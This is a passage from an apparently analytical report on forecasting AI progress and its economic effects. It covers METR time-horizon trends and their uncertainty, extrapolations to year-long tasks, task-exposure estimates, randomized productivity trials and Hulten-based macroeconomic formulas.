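| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |

A forecaster who picks the last row instead of the first gets almost five times as much growth in one year. The faster rates are also less certain, because they come from fewer models and depend more on the choice of tasks. With the older set of tasks, METR got doubling times of 165 days instead of 131, and 109 instead of 89. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or 105 days, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

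Two outside analysts have reworked METR's data. One of the resulting papers, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allows for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every estimate is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the error grew with task length. This could have happened if METR had stronger people do the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

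Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range between GPT-4, released in March 2023 with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 with one of about 40. Some of the fast growth in horizons since 2023 must come from how little difficulty rises in that range.

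Horizons kept growing, from 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 2.6 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.9 months. But METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which puts the doubling time since o3 anywhere from 7.6 months down to 2. Comparing these two models therefore cannot establish whether growth has sped up.

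### Where the tasks run out

The interval is so wide because, to estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

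In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged the model "roughly on-trend", relying partly on information from Anthropic. That judgment is weaker evidence for the trend than a measured horizon would be.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Few good programmers can leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

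METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found progress increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons still double about every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks are too high, the latest horizons are too, and the trend looks faster than it is.

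### From 16 hours to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. To get from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 2,000, models need log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7.0 doublings. That takes 2.0 years at 105 days per doubling, or 3.7 years at 196 days. Counting from the spring of 2026, a model would reach a horizon of one working year in the spring of 2028 or around the start of 2030.

The starting point is uncertain too, so the table below also uses both ends of the interval for Mythos Preview and the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra.

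| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Years at 105 days | Years at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The choice of doubling time changes the answer more than the full range of starting points does. Extrapolating at either rate also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. The trend from GPT-2's two seconds to 16 hours covers about 15 doublings over seven years, and the calculation extends it by almost half that number of doublings, to tasks longer than any that people have been timed on.

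*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Since 2024, much of AI companies' progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. This used a small share of their computing power at first, so they could increase it quickly. Once it uses a large share, they can expand it only as fast as they buy chips. The post therefore predicts a return to doublings of about seven months in 2026 or 2027, but allows that growth could speed up instead if AI makes AI research faster. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November suggests that the slowdown has not started.

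Whether and where AI capability growth will level off cannot be predicted from past data. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data for models released up to March 2025 better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It also notes that the early part of a curve that levels off looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would imply completely different ceilings.

### What a half-chance of success leaves out

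Few employers would hand over a year of work for an even chance of getting it back done. The formula can be rearranged to give the length of task, *t*ₚ, at which a model succeeds with probability *p*:

*t*ₚ = *h* × 2^(−ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / β)

If a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon one-fifth as long, β is about 0.6. The curve then gives the task lengths for higher success rates.

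| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

If β stays constant as models improve, all these horizons double at the same rate, and the 99 percent horizon stays 7.7 doublings behind the 50 percent horizon. Models would then reach 99 percent success on 16-hour tasks about 2.2 years after first reaching 50 percent if the horizons double every 105 days, or about 4.1 years after if they double every 196 days.

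The last row is only an illustration, since METR does not report a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. METR does report 80 percent horizons and has found that they grow about as fast as the 50 percent ones, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* disagreed in early 2026, noting that Opus 4.6 was well above the 50 percent trend but only on the 80 percent trend. That could mean reliability has started to lag, or that the 50 percent estimate was too high by chance.

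### Work outside the test

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that software can check. METR also looked at nine benchmarks in science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and reports that horizons there grew at roughly the original seven-month pace, though their levels varied widely. It expects the longest horizons across all economically valuable tasks to be on the order of thousands of times the shortest. A week-long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how long a task a model can manage in bookkeeping or architecture. In some fields, task length may be the wrong measure of difficulty. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, longer projects were no harder for the models.

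AI companies have begun to publish results on work that their own staff assign to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents used by the company's researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. The 46 percent success rate puts the agents' 50 percent horizon on this research work at around two to four hours, less than a tenth of the one-week working horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

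Some of that difference comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR times newcomers to a project, who have to learn how the code works before they can change it. OpenAI's researchers already know their code, so a task that takes one of them three hours might take a newcomer a day or more. METR says its human times probably overstate how long a professional would need in their usual job.

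The gap is larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, both at 80 percent success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that Naam estimates the real horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

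This comparison has two problems. Naam derived the horizons on the METR side from the models' scores on other benchmarks rather than from METR's own measurements. The 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one in five of the tasks employees assign is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, even a perfect model cannot succeed on more than 80 percent of them, and its 80 percent horizon is close to zero. The gap between the 50 percent horizons is therefore a better guide.

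Forecasters most need to know whether the gap is growing. A constant gap of 33 times is five doublings, so real work would follow METR's trend about a year and a half later at 105 days per doubling. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, real work is on a slower trend, and dates taken from METR's chart will be too early by a growing margin. Four months at one company is too short a record to establish this.

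Models also do worse on METR's new open-ended tasks when answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models are improving at this kind of work too, but METR has too few such tasks to estimate how fast.

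### Other measures of progress

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index by fitting S-shaped curves, as METR does, but it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores themselves, without using the time humans take on tasks. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 11, it reported in its newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, set by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months.

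The index's roughly linear rise is consistent with the exponential rise in time horizons. If horizons double every 105 days, or about 3.5 times a year, each doubling corresponds to about four points on the index. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units like those on a thermometer, so nobody can say whether capability "really" grows exponentially. A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting something with a natural unit, such as the cost of a finished piece of work.

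A change of pace on one scale is still informative, especially if it appears on others. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on Epoch's index also became about twice as fast in early 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the period since then, using a version of the index that includes Anthropic's unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

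A single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change of pace before or after, can also fit the data from the public models alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. A forecaster who extends the slope needs to know whether progress jumped or sped up, because a jump may not happen again. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

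Cost is a third measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Costs fell unusually fast on this test, by 750-fold overall or more than 80-fold a year. Falling costs mean that more firms can afford what the best models could already do, but they don't show that the best models can do anything new, so a forecast needs separate rates for cost and capability.

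### What the mathematical proofs add

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

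Memorization can't explain these results. A model can score well on an old benchmark because the answers, or close copies of them, were in its training data, but nobody had a proof of these statements for a model to memorize. The systems completed proofs that no person had published, though they may have drawn on people's ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

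The proofs are hard to place on METR's chart because no person had completed the work, so any human time for it would be a guess. They also took very large efforts. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours. METR measures how often a single agent succeeds over six runs per task, while the proof shows what a company can get from thousands of agents on a problem it has chosen.

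Such a large search works because each attempt is easy to check. Suppose each attempt has one chance in a thousand of producing a correct proof. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent, and a proof checker such as Lean can find it automatically. But if 10,000 agents each write a business plan, someone has to read them all, and may not know which was best until years later. Easy checking also helps in training, since reinforcement learning depends on identifying which attempts succeeded.

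The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can do original work at the highest level when software can check the result. They weaken any forecast that assumes models can only recombine known answers. But they are weak evidence about how fast AI is progressing in management, sales or design, where a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is useless.

### Observations that would test the trend

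The most useful new data would be how long people take to complete long tasks. Having three people each attempt twenty 160-hour tasks would cost METR about $480,000 at its minimum rate, which is little compared with what AI companies spend. If the same people also did shorter tasks, METR could check whether it has been using more skilled people for harder tasks. The tasks would have to be new and private so that no model could have trained on them. If horizons kept doubling every three or four months on these tasks, the most serious doubts about the recent trend would go away.

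Predictions made in advance are a good test because nobody can adjust them to fit the results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* checks one about models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. An earlier study, *Think Fast*, used data up to April 2026 to predict that these models' time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solves so many of the tasks. Lee calculated in April 2026 that if horizons doubled every six or seven months, as they had at the older pace, models would reach week-long tasks in 2027. If the November estimate is right, they reached them in 2026. Both predictions were too slow, which so far counts against a return to the old pace.

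To test reliability, METR could publish the doubling times of both the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons each time it updates the chart. If the 80 percent horizon stayed flat while the 50 percent horizon kept doubling, models would sometimes be succeeding at longer tasks without becoming much more reliable. For untidy work, the best source would be a series like OpenAI's, with the same kinds of assigned tasks, an explicit rule for impossible ones, and several years of results from more than one company. If success on those tasks rose as fast as METR's chart implies, the chart would be a fair guide to work in AI companies, and other industries could run the same comparison.

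Researchers also need to hold the budget fixed, because a model that gets more attempts, more time or more helpers will usually finish longer tasks. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. If testers gave every model the same dollar budget per task, the trend would reflect both better models and cheaper computing, which is what a business wants to know. They could also run last year's model with this year's budget to see how much of the gain came from spending. Spending per task cannot keep growing tenfold a year for long, so any part of the trend that depends on that growth would have to slow first.

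## From a capable model to time saved on a job

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what a model does alone, but most paid work still involves a person. To estimate productivity from capability, a forecaster therefore needs two more numbers, exposure and the gain per task. Exposure is the share of work tasks on which AI could save substantial time at equal quality. The gain per task is the net time AI saves on one instance of a task. Researchers estimate both in several ways, and their results differ widely.

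### Ratings, simulations and records of use

Most exposure estimates start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 18,796 tasks in 1,016 occupations. One task of a computer programmer, for example, is to write, analyze, review and rewrite programs. Researchers rate which tasks AI can speed up, then average their ratings across the tasks in each occupation.

The best-known estimates come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic report an average score of 0.94 for computer and mathematical occupations, which include programmers.

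The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the half credit for software that may not exist yet. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the Americans who work in occupations with an average score above 0.5. On the same 2023 judgments, the count is 5.5 million if tasks that need such software get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. Measurement can't settle which is right, because the choice depends on how much unbuilt software should count today.

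Exposure scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rules and produced average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. A rise in rated exposure from one year to the next may therefore come from a change of rater. Yet the old scores are still in use, and Acemoglu's forecast takes its figure of 19.9 percent for the share of exposed tasks from them.

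A rater sees only a description of the task and can easily miss the parts that AI can't do. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, try to avoid this by simulating the work. In their system, EconEvals, a language model plays a worker, splits a task into steps and estimates the minutes each step takes. It then reads a chatbot's actual answer to a request for help with the task and estimates how many minutes the answer would save on each step. The system runs this three times and takes the median saving.

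In one simulation of the programming task, the chatbot saves the worker 25 of the 45 minutes needed for the core algorithm, but only 10 of the 45 minutes needed to read the existing code. Savings across the eight steps range from 22 to 56 percent, and only two steps reach the 50 percent threshold that the 2023 ratings use to count a task as exposed. EconEvals uses a threshold of 25 percent.

By that standard, 46.6 percent of occupations have at least half of their tasks exposed. The figure was 68.7 percent when Wan and colleagues instead used a rating method updated for current models. For example, the rating method gives a time saving of 80 to 100 percent for taking restaurant reservations, but the simulation gives 0 to 25 percent, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't update the waiting list or call customers.

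EconEvals covers only chatbots. Agents can operate software themselves, so EconEvals probably understates the time they can save. The minutes are also a model's guesses and could be too high or too low.

Massenkoff and McCrory measure observed exposure, the share of work tasks on which people are seen to use AI substantially. They give each task a score:

score = [at least 100 work uses] × [2023 rating of at least 0.5] × α

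Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor α runs from 0.5, when people use Claude as a helper, to 1, when Claude does the task by itself. An occupation's observed exposure is the average score of its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Programmers have the highest exposure, at 75 percent.

| Method | Who or what decides | Result for programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (2023) | People and GPT-4, from a description of the task | 94% average score in computer and mathematical occupations |
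| Simulation (2026) | A model that plays the worker and estimates minutes | 22 to 56% of the time saved on each step of one task |
| Observed use (2026) | Records of what people do with Claude | 75% for programmers, 33% in computer and mathematical occupations |

The 75 percent doesn't mean that AI does three-quarters of programmers' work. A task passes the usage test once it makes up about 0.0025 percent of Claude's traffic, whether programmers use Claude for one in a hundred instances of the task or for nearly all of them. Observed exposure can therefore greatly overstate how much work people do with AI. It also understates how many tasks AI could help with, because it misses other companies' models and specialized products, such as those lawyers use.

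Wan and colleagues found little or no Claude use for 79.4 percent of the tasks they rate as exposed. People may do some of these with other tools, and some of the savings may exist only in the simulation.

The share of tasks can also differ greatly from the share of working time. By the 2023 method, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including treatment plans and record keeping. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimate that these tasks take only 16 percent of the therapist's working time. When they weighted tasks by time, 11 of the 25 occupations on the most exposed list changed, with analytical jobs replacing clerical ones. A forecaster who multiplies a share of tasks by a saving in hours will overstate the effect on jobs like the therapist's and understate it on some analytical ones.

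### Timing people with and without AI

The gain per task is easier to measure, because researchers can time people. In an early and influential study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15 percent, and less experienced and lower-skilled agents gained more, as Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *The Jagged Global Economy*.

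In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran such trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 percent. That assistant suggested code as the developer typed, while today's agents write whole programs. METR (2026) points out that, apart from its own trials, most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, so trials at firms provide little evidence about current agents.

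In METR's own first trial, by contrast, AI slowed developers down. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. They chose the tasks, and METR randomly selected the ones on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19 percent longer (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent), as METR (2026) notes in an update on its later work. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

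The result is good evidence that people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because the developers knew their code unusually well and used AI tools from early 2025.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the 47 new developers, they took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so the data alone don't establish a speedup.

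METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has seven five-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent of the time, and three 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 61 percent of the time. If the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of 10 percent.

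METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR now calls the trial an unreliable guide to AI's current effect and is looking for other designs. One option is to give developers fixed tasks so they can't hold any back, but those tasks would be less like their real work.

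### From 8 percent a year to 20 percent in a decade

A long-range forecast needs an estimate of how the gain per task changes as models improve. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 models or no AI. The tasks, such as evaluating vendor contracts, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable task and another $15 if experts graded the work highly.

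People with AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute. Base pay was fixed per task, so they did about 1.8 tasks in the time one took without AI, saving about 45 percent of the time on each task. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8 percent, which is slow compared with the growth of METR's time horizons.

One reason may be that people made the best models' work worse. On analytical and writing tasks, those models scored above 6 out of 7 for quality when working alone, but people who used AI averaged about 4.3 no matter how good their model was. A forecast based on this trial assumes that people will keep editing AI's work in this way. If they learn to leave good work alone, or firms take them out of the process, gains could grow faster than 8 percent a year.

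The trial also provides little evidence about agents, because participants had plain chatbots with few tools. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, the yearly improvement was 4.8 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Merali uses these results to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The first number is the share of exposed tasks from the 2023 ratings, the second is the gain per task, and the third is labor's share of costs. For the gain per task, Merali starts with the 81.3 percent gain and assumes task time falls by 8 percent a year for five years, to the middle of the decade. This gives 1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751, or 175 percent more output per minute.

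The formula comes from Acemoglu, who uses a cost saving of 27 percent as the second factor. A cost saving can't exceed 100 percent. Someone who produces 175 percent more per minute needs 1 / 2.751 = 36 percent of the original time for each task, a saving of 64 percent. With 64 percent, the formula gives 0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 = 7 percent instead of 20 percent.

The 7 percent gain holds if firms want the same amount of each task as before. The gain is about 12 percent if they buy more of the tasks that get cheaper, keeping their spending on each task the same.

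Merali also leaves out the diffusion share, which accounts for suitable work that people still do without AI. Merali in effect sets this share to 100 percent, on the grounds that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. Acemoglu's result of 0.71 percent implies that firms can profitably use AI for about 23 percent of exposed work within ten years, because 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007. The low cost of running a model is a good reason to think 23 percent is too low, but firms also have to connect AI to their systems, train staff and check the results. At 23 percent, the gains of 7 and 12 percent shrink to 1.7 and 2.7 percent.

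The trend is uncertain, since its p-value of about 0.04 corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to about 15 percent a year. This uncertainty matters less than the missing diffusion share, because the formula gives 5 percent with no further progress and 9 percent with progress of 15 percent a year. The exposure share of 19.9 percent, on the other hand, is probably too low, since models can now help with more tasks than GPT-4 could in 2023.

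The trial is good evidence that newer chatbots save professionals more time. But the 20 percent forecast depends mainly on substituting a gain in output for the cost saving in the formula, and on assuming that everyone uses AI.

### Why Claude conversations show larger gains

Other researchers estimate time savings from records of what people do with AI, and they get much larger gains than most trials. The log gain makes the results easier to compare:

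log gain = ln(time without AI / time with AI)

A log gain of 0 means no change, and 0.69 means the work takes half as long. The table converts each result to this measure.

| People or data | Change in time per task | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | +19% | −0.17 |
| New open-source developers, late 2025 | −4% | 0.04 |
| Customer-support agents | −13% | 0.14 |
| Returning open-source developers, late 2025 | −18% | 0.20 |
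| Developers at three companies | −21% | 0.23 |
| Consultants, analysts and managers | −45% | 0.60 |
| Claude conversations | −80% | 1.6 |

The last row comes from a method that Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic developed in 2025. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it, a language model reads a conversation with Claude and estimates how long the user would have taken without AI. The log gain of about 1.6 means that people work about five times as fast. Estimates drawn from trials and leading firms are 0.30 to 0.45, or 26 to 36 percent less time. A forecaster who uses 1.6 starts with a log gain per task about four times as large as those estimates.

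Much of the difference comes from which tasks each method includes. People usually turn to Claude when they expect it to help, so its conversations leave out most of the work it can't help with. In a trial, people do tasks they would have done anyway, including some that AI slows down. METR's late 2025 trial included too few of the tasks on which AI helps most.

Checking time explains more of it. A conversation usually ends when the user has an answer, so it doesn't record the time the user then spends testing and correcting that answer. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 minutes with Claude, which is a log gain of 1.6. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking and fixing the result, the task takes 42 minutes and the log gain falls to 0.36. Trials that time people until the work is done include those 30 minutes.

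A trial also measures how long the work takes without AI, while the conversation method relies on a model's estimate. Epoch AI had three models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An error of that size moves the log gain by 0.92, which is twice the highest log gain from trials and leading firms.

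According to the Codex estimates, 8 percent of working days among 41 core contributors in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

METR (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026. It found that AI made the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR calls this a "soft upper bound" and says the true gain in productivity is substantially lower.

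### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate what AI is worth, because people also use AI for tasks they wouldn't consider important enough to do themselves. A researcher might have AI build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand. This would count as a saving of nearly two days, even though the researcher would never have made the chart without AI.

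METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew that developers had badly misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

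Output at leading firms has the same problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates what this implies for a researcher's total output with a standard formula from economics:

*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Here *M* is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, which Kwa puts at half, and *U* is the increase in total output. The result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other research work. It depends much more on whether 8 times the code is worth 8 times as much.

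AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the useful increase is 4.4 times, and in Kwa's more detailed model research output increases by 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree. A 2.5-fold increase would be a log gain of 0.9 on the whole job, well above the range from trials and leading firms. But Anthropic's staff build these tools and may gain more from them than other companies' employees.

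### Why exposure does not predict output or job losses

High exposure means AI could save time on many of a worker's tasks. For output to rise, people have to use AI and do something valuable with the time they save. If AI halves the time a massage therapist spends on paperwork and the other exposed tasks, it frees 8 percent of the working week. The therapist produces more only if enough clients want the extra appointments.

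The effect on jobs also depends on demand. Suppose programmers become twice as fast. If customers want the same amount of software, companies need half as many programmers. If cheaper software leads customers to order twice as much, companies need as many programmers as before, and if orders triple, they have to hire more. Exposure scores don't indicate which will happen.

Earlier forecasts of job losses have gone wrong in this way. Massenkoff and McCrory mention a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

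In a study Anthropic published in March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers with no observed exposure. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The method should detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have caught a large wave of layoffs but could have missed a small one.

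AI may have reduced the hiring of young people. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI was 14 percent lower than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. Those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school, so some of them would not appear in the unemployment figures.

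## The formula that turns task savings into productivity growth

Exposure scores and time savings describe single tasks. To estimate their combined effect on national output, most forecasters use Hulten's theorem, a rule the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Haskel and Corrado call the method "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing one, yet the forecasts they cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year. If most forecasters share a method, much of their disagreement must come from their inputs.

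### How the rule works

Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods and services, of which $60 pays for labor and $40 for capital. AI can help with 20 percent of the labor, or $12 worth. Firms use AI for half of that work, or $6 worth, and it cuts the cost of that half by 30 percent, or $1.80. The economy can now make the same output for $98.20. If the freed workers and money go to equally productive uses elsewhere, the same resources produce about 1.8 percent more, which means TFP rises by the same percentage.

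As a formula:

TFP gain ≈ *s* × *m* × *d* × *a*

Here *s* is labor's share of income, *m* is the share of work tasks that AI affects, *d* is the diffusion share, and *a* is the saving per task. Tasks are weighted by their cost.

Hulten showed why costs are the right weights. In a competitive market, the price firms pay for a task is about what a little more of it is worth to them. A forecaster can therefore use a task's share of total costs to work out how much output rises when the task gets slightly cheaper, without knowing how all the tasks in the economy fit together. Korinek and colleagues point out that the total gain doesn't depend on whether AI replaces workers or helps them, because only the fall in cost counts.

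### Why two forecasts with the same formula differ tenfold

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to the United States over ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

If AI can help with 20 percent of tasks, firms can profitably use it for 23 percent of those, it saves 27 percent of the labor cost, and labor receives 53.5 percent of the value that exposed work adds, then TFP rises by 0.66 percent in total. An earlier version used a labor share of 57 percent, which gave the better-known figure of 0.71 percent.

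In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu gave the same calculation as 4.6 percent of tasks times a gain of about 14 percent. The 4.6 percent is 0.20 × 0.23, and the 14 percent is the 27 percent labor saving expressed as a share of all costs. He said the share of tasks is small because AI isn't reliable enough. Doctors, for example, could use it for diagnosis only if models became much more reliable.

Acemoglu also calculated a lower figure, under 0.55 percent, because the trials behind the 27 percent used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that 0.71 percentage points a year would be plausible, but cautioned that Acemoglu meant 0.71 percent over the whole decade.

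Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain about ten times as large:

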